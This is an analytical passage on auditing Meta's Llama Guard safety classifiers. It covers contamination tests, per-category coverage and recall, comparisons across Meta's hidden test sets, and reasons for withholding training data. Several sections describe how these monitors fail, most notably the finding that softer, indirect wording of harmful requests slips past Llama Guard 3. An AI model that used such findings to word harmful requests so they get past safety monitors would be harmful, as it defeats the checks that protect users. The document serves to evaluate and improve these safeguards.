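Difficult questions are more useful for detecting contamination than easy ones. If Llama Guard is very confident about a borderline question but unsure about twenty close variants, it may have been trained on that question. The auditor must also guess which label Meta used, because training raises the probability of Meta's label, which may differ from the benchmark's.

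The training format makes contamination even harder to detect. Inan and colleagues varied which harm categories each input listed and in what order, so an auditor can't reconstruct the exact input used with a given prompt and would have to average the model's scores over many versions of the list.

Llama Guard and the Llama models it is built on both have open weights, so an auditor testing for contamination can run the same prompts through both and compare the results. This removes much of the effect of some texts being easier than others. However, fine-tuning on red-team prompts could make all such prompts more predictable to the model, including those Meta never used, and the comparison does not remove that effect.

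The prompts in Anthropic's test file closely resemble those in its training file. According to the Llama Guard 2 card, Meta's internal sets follow Anthropic's own split. If so, the test prompts were not in Meta's training portion, and they could serve as the reference set that dataset inference needs. However, the original Llama Guard paper describes a random split, so this may not hold for the first version.

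The signal would still be weak. If Meta used only about a quarter of the prompts in Anthropic's training file, the average difference between the two files would be a quarter as large as if it had used them all. Detecting a difference that small takes about sixteen times as many examples, and the cleaned test file has only 2,304. Researchers could therefore conclude very little from a negative result, and a positive one would only confirm Meta's own statement that it used some of the prompts.

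### Extracting the training examples

An auditor who could make Llama Guard reproduce its training examples would not need statistics. In a standard extraction test, which Lau and colleagues used for comparison, the researcher gives a model the first 50 tokens of a document, lets it write the next 50, and measures how long the output matches the original. The extraction test separated datasets used in training from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.95 for Lau and colleagues' own method. The extraction test worked best on repetitive text such as computer code.

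Llama Guard is a poor candidate for this test. Most of the prompts are short (the questions in BeaverTails average about 14 words), so little text would be left to complete after the opening. Meta also trained the model to answer with a verdict instead of continuing the conversation. Even if Llama Guard completed one of Anthropic's prompts word for word, the underlying Llama model might have learned the text from the public web, so the auditor would have to check whether that model completes it equally well.

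Meta's own responses would be better evidence because they have never been public, but that also means the auditor would have nothing to compare Llama Guard's output with, and a fluent answer could be newly generated. The model's labels don't show whether a prompt was in its training data either, since it gives a verdict on every prompt.

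## Policy coverage: which harms the training examples represent

An auditor has to decide which harms to test, even with test questions that Llama Guard has never seen. The obvious place to start is the taxonomy, which lists the harms Meta wants the classifier to detect. It doesn't show how many training examples cover each harm, and some may have thousands while others have almost none.

Meta has published the harm categories for every version of Llama Guard, but only a summary of its guideline for labelling examples. The summary has a few sentences per category for the first version and often a single sentence for later ones. For example, the Llama Guard 4 card reposted on Hugging Face defines Sexual Content only as "Responses that contain erotica". Meta has published the number of training examples in each category only for the first version.

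A harm can be in the taxonomy and the guideline but missing from the examples. Since Llama Guard 2, the self-harm category has included disordered eating. Even if Meta's guideline explained exactly when diet advice becomes dangerous, the training set might still contain no conversations about diets. Inan and colleagues allowed for such gaps in the first Llama Guard paper: "we don't claim that we have perfect coverage of our policy".

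### The counts for the first version

The table shows how many prompts and responses Meta's red team put in each category. The fourth column is a quarter of each category's prompts, the share that Inan and colleagues set aside for testing. The last column gives the recall they measured on test prompts when the input listed only that category.

| Category | Prompts | Responses | Expected test prompts | Recall on test prompts |
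|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 | 979 | 0.884 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 | 438 | 0.868 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 | 142 | 0.910 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 | 71 | 0.811 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 | 42 | 0.943 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 96 | 22 | 0.885 |

Prompts about criminal planning outnumber those about self-harm 44 to 1. A 3:1 split of the 89 self-harm prompts leaves about 67 for training and 22 for testing.

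With 22 test prompts, a single mistake moves recall by 4.5 points. Suppose the model catches 20 of them, a recall of 91%. For samples this small, statisticians often use the Wilson interval to work out the range in which the true recall probably lies:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of unsafe test prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for self-harm is 72% to 97%, so the model might miss as few as 3% of self-harm prompts or as many as 28%. For criminal planning, with about 979 test prompts, the margin is only two percentage points either way.

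The actual test set was slightly larger than 22 examples. Inan and colleagues report a precision of 0.821 and a recall of 0.885 on self-harm prompts, which fit 23 catches, 5 false alarms and 3 misses, or 26 unsafe prompts. Their figures for self-harm responses fit 21 catches and 7 misses, a recall of 75% with an interval from 57% to 87%.

Categories with more examples did not consistently have higher recall. Guns & Illegal Weapons had the highest recall with only 166 prompts, and Sexual Content had the lowest with 283. The underlying Llama 2 model had probably learned a good deal about guns before Meta trained it as a classifier. A small count is therefore a reason to test a category, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is weak there.

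Counts by category also don't show how many examples address each harm within a category. Criminal Planning covers arson, kidnapping and theft, and its 3,915 prompts could include thousands about theft and a handful about arson.

Other developers do publish such counts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a guard classifier whose data carry Russian category names, gives the number of training rows for 14 categories, including 3,742 for self-harm, but leaves one other category out of the breakdown. The paper describes its taxonomy as one deployment policy and advises operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retune the model.

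### Llama Guard 2's misses

For Llama Guard 2, Meta published no training counts but did report how often the model missed unsafe responses in each category of its in-house test set. The model card, which *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces, gives these figures:

| Category | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 4.2% |
| Privacy | 5.7% |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.2% |
| Intellectual Property | 9.9% |
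| Hate | 19.0% |
| Specialized Advice | 19.2% |
| Sexual Content | 22.9% |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 26.3% |
| Child Exploitation | 26.7% |
| Sex Crimes | 27.5% |
| Self-Harm | 27.7% |

Meta counted a harmful response as caught if the model labeled it unsafe, even under the wrong category. The misses are therefore harmful responses that a filter using the model would have let through.

Meta does not give the number of test items per category, which makes the differences hard to judge. The 26.7% for Child Exploitation could be 4 misses out of 15 or 40 out of 150. With 15 items, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 52%, and with 150, from 20% to 34%.

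Self-harm was the rarest category in the first training set and the one Llama Guard 2 missed most often. A shortage of examples may not be the reason, because Llama Guard 2 missed fewer than 10% of the responses in each of Privacy and Intellectual Property, and the first version had no category for either. Meta may have added examples of both, or they may be easier to recognise.

The model card for Llama Guard 4 doesn't report results for each category. Meta averages them over 13 categories with equal weight, which keeps large categories from dominating but can hide a complete failure in small ones. The average English recall of 69% could come from a model that catches about 69% of violations in every category, or from one that catches all violations in nine categories and none in the other four.

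### Harms that depend on current facts

More training examples would not fix every gap. Meta left Elections and Defamation out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them requires up-to-date information and a way to check whether a statement is true. Llama Guard 3 covers both, but Meta warns in the model card that Defamation, Intellectual Property and Elections may require current factual knowledge. It recommends more complex systems for uses highly sensitive to these harms, and repeats the warning for Llama Guard 4.

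A chatbot that tells a voter the polls close at eight may be right in one state and wrong in another. A classifier that receives only the conversation can't check the closing time, no matter how many election examples it was trained on.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests of chatbot answers to refugees and asylum seekers, in which guardrails that read only the text often approved claims they could not verify, such as the existence of a charity. In a later workshop, 35 participants compared language-model judges with and without tools such as web search. The two kinds of judge agreed on 90% of verdicts, but in one case looking things up exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed.

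### Testing each category

Outsiders can look for gaps in coverage by writing their own test cases and running the classifier on them. If true recall is about 90%, measuring it to within five points takes about 140 unsafe items:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

For 14 categories, that makes nearly 2,000 unsafe items, plus safe ones to measure false alarms. A research group could build a set this size, but few public test sets have enough items in every category.

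Llama Guard's scores can vary widely between categories. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from the policies of particular fields, Llama Guard 4's scores on twelve kinds of risk in the legal field ranged from 0.25 to 0.91, and Llama Guard 3-8B's ranged from 0 to 0.91. Meta did not design its taxonomy around these policies, so a low score may reflect a harm that Meta did not intend to cover.

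### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can find out what a classifier reacts to by testing it on pairs of prompts that differ in one feature. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains why such pairs are also useful in training. If most training examples that contain violent words are labelled unsafe, a classifier can do well by reacting to the words, and it will then block journalists and people seeking help. The HaloGuard developers therefore paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words, so that only the intent differed.

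In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three public datasets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne then set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real users.

| Classifier | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged |
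|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |

All three flagged fewer requests when the wording was softer, and Llama Guard 3 had the largest drop. This matters in practice because the study's chatbot, Google's Gemma 4, answered far more of the softer requests. It refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer, and Llama Guard 3 did not flag 321 of these.

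One possible explanation, which outsiders can't check, is that Meta's training prompts mostly state their purpose openly.

### Testing other languages

A low score in a foreign language looks like a lack of examples in that language, but the English score has to be checked first. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic language:

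| Classifier | English | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 46.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 44.4 |
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 17.3 |

WildGuard's results are excellent in English and poor in Arabic. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, scores about the same in all four languages, including two that Meta does not list as supported, so language can't be the main reason for its low scores here. A likelier cause is that Llama Guard has no category for profanity or general rudeness, which a toxicity benchmark may count as unsafe. The test settings also matter, since *BabelSafe* reports higher F1 scores on RTP-LX, 64 for Llama Guard 3-8B and 57 for Llama Guard 4.

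*BabelSafe* pairs harmful questions with similar harmless ones in 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately. Its rules come from 17 regulations and policy documents on AI. For each rule, a language model wrote a plain question that breaks it and a similar one that doesn't. The model then rewrote the harmful questions as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with local details, and wrote harmless counterparts that mention the same dangerous subjects.

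| Classifier | Plain questions: recall | Plain questions: false positive rate | Rewritten questions: recall | Rewritten questions: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Llama Guard 3-1B had the best recall of the three Llama Guard models, but it flagged the matched safe questions just as often as the unsafe ones, so its verdicts were no better than guesses.

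Llama Guard 3-8B's 3% recall on rewritten questions has several possible causes. Six of the 13 language settings are outside Meta's supported list. Some of the rules concern developing and deploying AI systems, which Llama Guard's taxonomy does not address. The researchers also gave gpt-oss-safeguard an advantage by including the relevant rule with each question. An auditor could separate these causes by keeping only the supported languages, choosing rules that match Meta's categories, and adding the rule to Llama Guard's input.

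### Changing the taxonomy in the input

An auditor can also keep the conversation the same and change the policy. For example, they can delete the violated category from the input of a conversation that Llama Guard flags, then run it again. The verdict should change to "safe", because Meta trained the first version to ignore unlisted categories. If it stays "unsafe", the model is relying more on what it learned in training than on the categories listed in the input.

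The opposite test is to add a category. According to Meta's documentation, users can give either the names of categories or their full descriptions. In the thread that celmore25 started about competitors of JP Morgan, Meta's team member also tried adding a sentence to the conversation stating that Goldman Sachs was a competitor. This raised the "unsafe" score to 0.202, well below 0.5, so Llama Guard 2 still did not apply the new rule.

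Other guard classifiers have similar trouble. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that models trained on fixed safety categories struggle with rules written by users, such as a company's rule that its chatbot must not offer refunds. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers and found that many could spot risky content but did not consistently change their verdict when the policy changed. An operator therefore can't assume that adding a harm to the taxonomy will make up for missing training examples.

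### When a different policy looks like an error

All of these tests need labels, and the labels depend on the policy that annotators apply, so a difference in policy can look like a failure of coverage. For example, BeaverTails has 14 categories, including controversial topics and non-violent unethical behaviour, neither of which Llama Guard's taxonomy lists. Ji and colleagues had annotators label a question-answer pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category, and the annotators labelled 57% of the pairs in the smaller release unsafe.

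Suppose a user wants to get out of a friend's wedding, and the assistant suggests inventing a sick child. A BeaverTails annotator could reasonably call this unethical and label it unsafe. None of Llama Guard's categories covers it, so "safe" is the right verdict under Meta's policy, but the benchmark would count that verdict as a miss. Meta notes in the Llama Guard 2 model card that BeaverTails has a lower threshold for calling something unsafe.

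Suleymanov and colleagues tested several classifiers on eight datasets. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 both did worst on BeaverTails, where they classified 53% and 50% of the items correctly, compared with 80% for WildGuard. BeaverTails' stricter policy probably explains part of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from a sibling project of BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 and 4 classified 87% and 84% correctly.

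Some BeaverTails labels also contradict one another. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examined a release with 33,396 rows and found only 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs, each of which appeared more than once. For 3,075 of them (28%), some copies had the label "safe" and others "unsafe". A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least one label for each pair with conflicting labels.

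Averages over several benchmarks make policy differences even harder to see. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average F1 scores for response classification of 65.1 for Llama Guard 3, 64.4 for Llama Guard 4 and 77.9 for WildGuard. These averages are weighted by benchmark size, so a large benchmark with a stricter policy can lower a model's average considerably.

An auditor can check whether a low score comes from a difference between the benchmark's policy and Meta's by having people relabel a sample of the supposed misses under Meta's published definitions. If most are safe under those definitions, the score mainly reflects the difference in policy. Any that are still unsafe are real failures, though Meta's definitions may be too short to settle some cases.

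### What a failure leaves open

If relabelling confirms that Llama Guard 3 misses many indirect requests that Meta's policy forbids, the cause could be the same as for any wrong verdict. The training data may have too few relevant examples or labels that contradict the policy, or the model may have learned poorly from the data.

One of Karne's experiments suggests that the harmless examples could also be responsible. Training Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of each harmful request raised its recall from 0.24 to 0.98 on the requests that Gemma 4 answered. Without the alternative wordings, recall reached only 0.42. The training also caused more false alarms, so Karne added harmless prompts that look dangerous. These undid all of the improvement on other benchmarks, because the model learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety.

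When it trained Llama Guard 3, Meta also used harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse. These may have taught the classifier the same habit, in which case its misses would come from examples in the training data. Testing this would require retraining the model without those prompts, which only Meta has.

Good test results don't reveal the training data either. If Llama Guard flags all 300 of an auditor's prompts about disordered eating, the true miss rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1%:

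1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An operator can use that result, but it doesn't show that Meta had any training examples about eating disorders, since the knowledge may have come from the underlying Llama model. It also doesn't extend to slang or long conversations if the auditor tested neither. Someone with the training data could count the examples for each subject in the guideline, which would point to weak spots that no outside tester had thought of.

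### When Llama Guard is the judge

Gaps in coverage also affect research on other models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. The most common classifier for judging harmfulness was Llama Guard, which ten papers used. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A study that relies on Llama Guard without defining harm adopts Meta's policy, along with any gaps in the training examples.

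Wan and colleagues also ran an attack on two Llama chat models and had eight judges assess the same 1,040 responses. The first author labelled 48 responses as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 45 of those and 20 others, which gives a success rate of 6.3% instead of 4.6%. The researchers left the category list out of Llama Guard 3's input, so the result may not hold for normal use. A second annotator might also have labelled some responses differently.

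Llama Guard 3 also overcounted harmful responses in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). It agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 items, and in all five disagreements it flagged a response that the raters considered safe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard to measure a new safety-training method and then checked the results with a DeepSeek-based judge. Llama Guard labeled 252 responses as unsafe before training and safe after it. The second judge confirmed only 146 of these changes, mostly because it rated the original response safe too. Either judge could be wrong, but the size of the measured improvement depends on which one a researcher uses.

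Llama Guard can also undercount, so researchers can't correct for this by assuming that it always overcounts. Llama Guard 3-8B caught only 5% of the unsafe responses in *BabelSafe*, which avoid openly malicious language.

Uneven coverage can also distort comparisons between models. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier, another common judge, missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3. Fourteen of the 16 misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The classifier's results therefore gave a success rate of 1.9% for Llama 3 and 4.4% for Llama 2, although the rates based on human labels differed little.

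Llama Guard 2's published miss rates show how large such an effect could be. Suppose two chatbots each give 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the first chatbot's all about violent crime and the second's all about self-harm. At miss rates of 4.2% for violent crime and 27.7% for self-harm, Llama Guard 2 would find about 96 harmful answers from the first and 72 from the second. A paper that reported these totals would wrongly conclude that the second chatbot was a quarter safer.

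Wan and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a small sample of human labels and considering more than one judge for comparisons. The sample should include every category that matters to the study, because a random sample might contain no self-harm cases.

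## What scores on unreleased test sets can show

Most of the scores that Meta publishes for Llama Guard come from in-house test sets, which are labelled examples that it does not release. With each new version, Meta has also run the previous version on the new test set. Outsiders can therefore compare how the same model did on two test sets, even though they can't read either.

### Each version on its own test and the next one

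| Model | Its own test | The next version's test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | F1 0.884, AUPRC 0.953 | F1 0.665, AUPRC 0.854 |
| Llama Guard 2 | F1 0.915, AUPRC 0.974 | F1 0.877, AUPRC 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, English | F1 0.939, AUPRC 0.985 | F1 about 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, single images | F1 0.938 | F1 about 0.30 |

Llama Guard 1's scores on its own test set are for responses. Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts. In the Llama Guard 2 card, which *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces, Meta doesn't say whether the main results cover prompts, responses or both.

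Meta never published Llama Guard 3-8B's F1 of 0.53, but it can be calculated from the Llama Guard 4 card, which gives the new model's results and their differences from the old model's. DeepInfra, a company that hosts AI models, reproduces the card in *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which lists recall, false positive rate and F1, in that order, followed by the three differences. Hugging Face (2025) spells out the same headings in its release post. In English, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%, with differences of +4, −3 and +8. Llama Guard 3-8B must therefore have had about 65%, 14% and 53%. If Meta meant relative changes instead of percentage points, its F1 would be 56%, still a very large fall from 94%.

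### How much of the fall comes from the mix of items

F1 falls as the share of unsafe items falls. Meta doesn't publish this share, but it follows from the precision P, the recall R and the false positive rate FPR:

unsafe items / safe items = P / (1 − P) × FPR / R

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models underlying Llama Guard 3, reports a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 for English responses:

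0.947 / 0.053 × 0.040 / 0.931 ≈ 0.77

That is 77 unsafe items for every 100 safe ones, so about 43% of the test was unsafe. Meta left precision out of the Llama Guard 4 card, but it can be recovered from F1 and recall:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.61 × 0.69 / (1.38 − 0.61) ≈ 0.55

The ratio of unsafe to safe items is then about 0.19, so 16% of the test is unsafe. The implied figures for Llama Guard 3-8B give 15%. Both models judged the same items, so the two percentages should agree, and their closeness also supports the reading of the columns.

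The next table starts with Llama Guard 3-8B's results on its own test and changes them step by step.

| Unsafe share | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 93% | 4% | 0.94 |
| 16% | 93% | 4% | 0.87 |
| 16% | 65% | 4% | 0.70 |
| 16% | 93% | 14% | 0.70 |
| 16% | 65% | 14% | 0.55 |

The different mix accounts for a fall to 0.87. The rest of the fall comes from the lower recall and higher false positive rate, neither of which depends on the share of unsafe items.

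The calculation is approximate because Meta averaged the Llama Guard 4 figures over 13 harm categories with equal weight. The average of 13 F1 scores is not the same as the F1 calculated from average recall and precision, and the 16% roughly describes a typical category but may not describe the whole test set. The averaging and rounding probably explain why the last row gives 0.55 instead of 0.53.

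Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, recommend balanced accuracy in *Balanced Accuracy*. This measure is the average of recall and the share of safe items that the model passes, so it doesn't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test set. For Llama Guard 3-8B, it falls from about 0.95 to about 0.76.

They also show how this affects comparisons of chatbots made with a classifier. The measured difference in how often two chatbots give harmful answers equals the true difference multiplied by (recall minus the false positive rate). If one chatbot gives harmful answers 10 percentage points more often than another, Llama Guard 3-8B would measure a gap of 8.9 points at the rates from its own test, but 5.1 points at the rates from the next test.

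AUPRC has the same weakness as F1. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that precision at a given recall changes with the ratio of unsafe to safe items. Some of Llama Guard 1's fall from 0.953 to 0.854 could therefore be due to a difference in this ratio, but Meta has not published enough about that test to work out how much.

### What else could have changed

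The rates behind the scores changed differently for each model. Figures marked "about" are calculated from Meta's published results, assuming where necessary that half the items in Llama Guard 2's test were unsafe.

| Model | Recall, own test | Recall, next test | False positive rate, own test | False positive rate, next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 87% | about 51% | about 11% | 3% |
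| Llama Guard 2 | about 88% | about 86% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 93% | about 65% | 4% | about 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 92% | about 31% | 2% | about 9% |

Meta attributes Llama Guard 1's drop in score to the expansion from 6 to 11 harm categories, and the rates fit that explanation well. A model that never learned to treat privacy violations as unsafe will miss them, but that gap should not make it flag more safe responses, and Llama Guard 1 flagged fewer.

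That explanation doesn't work for Llama Guard 3-8B, which did worse on both counts. Meta also defines the 13 categories in almost the same words in the model cards for versions 3 and 4. Several other explanations remain.

Llama Guard 4's test may be harder than the earlier ones because it contains more borderline cases. Outsiders can roughly compare the difficulty of the earlier tests because Meta also ran GPT-4, which isn't trained on any version's policy. GPT-4's F1 was 0.801 on Llama Guard 1's test responses, 0.796 on Llama Guard 2's test and 0.805 on Llama Guard 3's. Unless OpenAI's updates to GPT-4 cancelled out a change in difficulty, those three tests were about equally hard for it. Meta reports no GPT-4 score on Llama Guard 4's test, where one would be most useful. If outsiders had both the old and new test sets, they could compare their difficulty by running any model on each.

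**A changed policy.** Meta may have changed the detailed labelling guideline behind the published definitions, or its new annotators may have applied the old one differently. Suppose Llama Guard 3-8B was as accurate as before by the old standard. Its recall would appear to drop to 65% if the old annotators would have called 31% of the "unsafe" items safe, and its false positive rate would appear to rise to 14% if they would have called 11% of the "safe" items unsafe. Together, these disagreements would affect only about one label in seven, close to the share that Suleymanov and colleagues changed in their samples of two public datasets. Outsiders with both test sets could have the same annotators label a sample from each to see whether the standard had changed.

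If Llama Guard 3-8B was weak on rare categories, giving every category equal weight would lower its average. This probably explains only a small part of the fall. Chi and colleagues published an F1 for each category on the Vision model's own test, and the plain average of the 13 is 0.876, compared with 0.938 overall. Equal weighting lowered that model's score by about 6 points, while its score on Llama Guard 4's test was more than 60 points lower. The lowest F1 in any category was 0.698, more than twice the 0.30. Meta could settle this for the 8B model by publishing its results and item counts by category.

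Llama Guard 1's own test set was a random quarter of its dataset, so the same in-house model wrote the training and test responses, and the same red team labelled them. This test shows how well Llama Guard learned from its examples, but it may be much easier than judging an unfamiliar chatbot's answers.

Another result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that the type of response matters a lot. Meta used Llama Guard 3 to filter the answers of its largest chat model, Llama 3 405B, and measured how far harmful answers declined. If every blocked answer counted as harmless, the decline equals the classifier's recall on that chatbot's harmful answers:

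| Llama Guard 3-8B's recall on responses | English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test set | 93% | 81% |
| Harmful answers from Llama 3 405B | 75% | 48% on average |
| Llama Guard 4's test set | about 65% | about 45% |

In July 2024, Meta already had results for Llama Guard 3 closer to those it reported nine months later than to the headline score. One plausible reason is that a chatbot with safety training refuses blatant requests, so the harmful answers that remain are subtler. The English figure may be based on few cases, though. The declines for hate speech under three filter settings were 36%, 82% and 91%, which would fit 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 harmful answers.

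If Llama Guard 4's test set recorded which model wrote each response, outsiders could check whether the misses were concentrated among certain models. Without that record, they could still read the missed responses and compare them with those in the older test.

### Meta's case against comparisons

Meta has argued since the first version of Llama Guard that comparing scores across different safety policies is unfair. Inan and colleagues point out that even if two taxonomies matched, the policies could still set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. In the Llama Guard 4 card, Meta says it left out competitors because they are "typically not aligned with the specific safety policy" behind its classifier.

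A result from Alibaba's guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, supports this argument. The classifier can label an item "Controversial", and the operator decides whether that counts as safe or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, counting controversial prompts as safe instead of unsafe lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on Aegis from 91.4 to 76.0, but raised it on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 68.8 to 81.3. The model's weights were the same each time. Someone who saw only one of these four scores could easily mistake a difference in policy for a difference in quality.

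But the argument doesn't apply equally to every comparison. A general-purpose model can take Meta's categories as part of its input, as GPT-4 did in Meta's tests for the Llama Guard 3 card. Llama Guard 3-8B was trained on nearly the same published definitions as its successor, so its low score on the new test can't be attributed to a competitor's different policy.

If a fair test must follow Meta's labelling guideline, the hidden test set also becomes more important, because outsiders have only the published summary of the guideline and can't confidently build their own test.

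Meta hoped the industry would solve this by adopting the MLCommons taxonomy, which Meta has used since Llama Guard 2. MLCommons has since built a chatbot benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025), and had three people apply its standard to label each response in a sample of chatbot responses. These labelled responses would be well suited to testing Llama Guard, but MLCommons used them to train the benchmark's automatic judges and keeps them confidential. MLCommons also says it still needs clearer guidelines for annotators, so sharing a taxonomy has not removed the difficult cases.

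### Whether public benchmarks fill the gap

Anyone can read the items in a public benchmark and run every version of Llama Guard on them. Results on these benchmarks don't confirm Meta's claim that Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds its predecessor overall. In Alibaba's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3-8B on all seven English prompt benchmarks and six of the seven response benchmarks. Its average F1 for responses was 67.5, against 70.7 for Llama Guard 3-8B. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard classifier, reports a similar gap, 67.9 against 72.8.

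*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also shows Llama Guard 4 behind, but its scores for the two models on six response benchmarks are identical to Alibaba's, so they add no new evidence.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that changing the share of positive items, here the unsafe ones, can sometimes reverse a ranking by F1. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Llama Guard 4 had higher recall and a lower false positive rate on Meta's English test, and with those rates it would have the higher F1 at any mix. The public benchmarks must also differ from Meta's test in their items, their labels or how the researchers ran the models. Llama Guard 4 may have improved mainly at applying Meta's current guideline, which public benchmarks don't measure, or its gains may be limited to the kinds of examples in Meta's test.

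The choice of benchmark affects F1 far more than the choice between these two versions. Llama Guard 3-8B's F1 ranged from 45.2 to 89.8 across Alibaba's seven response benchmarks. All seven scores were below the 93.9 from its own test, although the benchmarks differ in policy and in their share of unsafe items.

Recall, which doesn't depend on that share, shows a similar gap for the first version. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in finance, medicine and law, reports that Llama Guard 1 missed 58% of unsafe responses on average across five public benchmarks. It missed 13% on Meta's original test and about half on the test Meta used for Llama Guard 2. The second test was a much better guide to its performance on other people's data, but a user in December 2023 had only the score from the first.

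## Reasons for withholding the data, and checks that do not require publishing it

### What Meta has said

Meta does not appear to have explained publicly why it keeps Llama Guard's training data private. In its launch announcement, *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta said it was releasing the model and its methodology in the name of "open and transparent science", but did not mention releasing the data. Inan and colleagues explain that only the prompts came from a public source, and that Meta produced the responses and labels itself. The announcement's description of the training data as "a mix of publicly-available datasets" might therefore mislead readers into thinking there was nothing left to release.

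Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) recommends Llama Guard 2 and mentions datasets the company has made public for machine translation, computer vision and fairness testing. It gives no reason for treating Llama Guard's training data differently.

Users have asked for the data. A discussion titled "Release of Training Data?" on the Hugging Face page for the first version, Meta's *LlamaGuard-7b*, had five thumbs-up and no visible replies more than two years after it was opened. In *Can you share the training dataset?*, GoominDev asked for the training data for Prompt Guard, a related Meta model that detects attempts to manipulate an AI system, and apparently got no answer either.

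The arguments below are therefore ones a developer in Meta's position could make. Meta may have had other reasons, or may never have considered releasing the data.

### The case for withholding, and the replies

The misuse argument holds only if the training set contains answers that would help someone do harm, that person could not easily get the same help elsewhere, and publication would make it available to them. It is plausible that the set contains such answers, since Meta jailbroke its own models to get unsafe responses. It is doubtful that the help in the 2023 data would be hard to get elsewhere, because the Anthropic prompts were already public and the responses came from a model much weaker than those anyone can download today.

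WildGuardMix also contains harmful answers, but Ai2 released it under terms of use. Dziri announced it together with WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 safety-training examples. Terms of use won't stop a determined person from misusing the data, so releasing it makes sense mainly if the harmful answers add little to what that person could already find.

The argument is stronger for some of the later data. An accurate, detailed answer about biological weapons could be dangerous, and Llama Guard has had a category for indiscriminate weapons since its second version. That is a reason to remove certain answers, but Meta could still publish a list of where its chosen prompts appear in Anthropic's files, with the red team's label next to each. The list would contain no harmful text, and outsiders could use it to check the prompt labels, search for benchmark questions and count the examples on each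 subject.

A second argument is that the law forbids sharing some material. Distributing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and some countries' laws also cover text. If Meta's data contained such material, Meta could not legally publish the complete set. But its own category labels should make it fairly easy to separate out the illegal items, so the law would probably not justify withholding the rest.

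NVIDIA's release of Aegis 2.0 shows that a dataset can be useful with parts missing. NVIDIA replaced the text of some prompts with "REDACTED" and gave identifiers for finding the originals in the public collection they came from. Illegal material has no public original, so outsiders still couldn't check the labels in that category.

Meta might also be unable to release the data if they contain personal information, or text and images it has no right to redistribute. These concerns look weak for the first version. Anthropic published hh-rlhf under a licence that permits redistribution, and Meta's own model wrote the responses, so Meta doesn't depend on another company's terms as Ai2 does with text from GPT-4.

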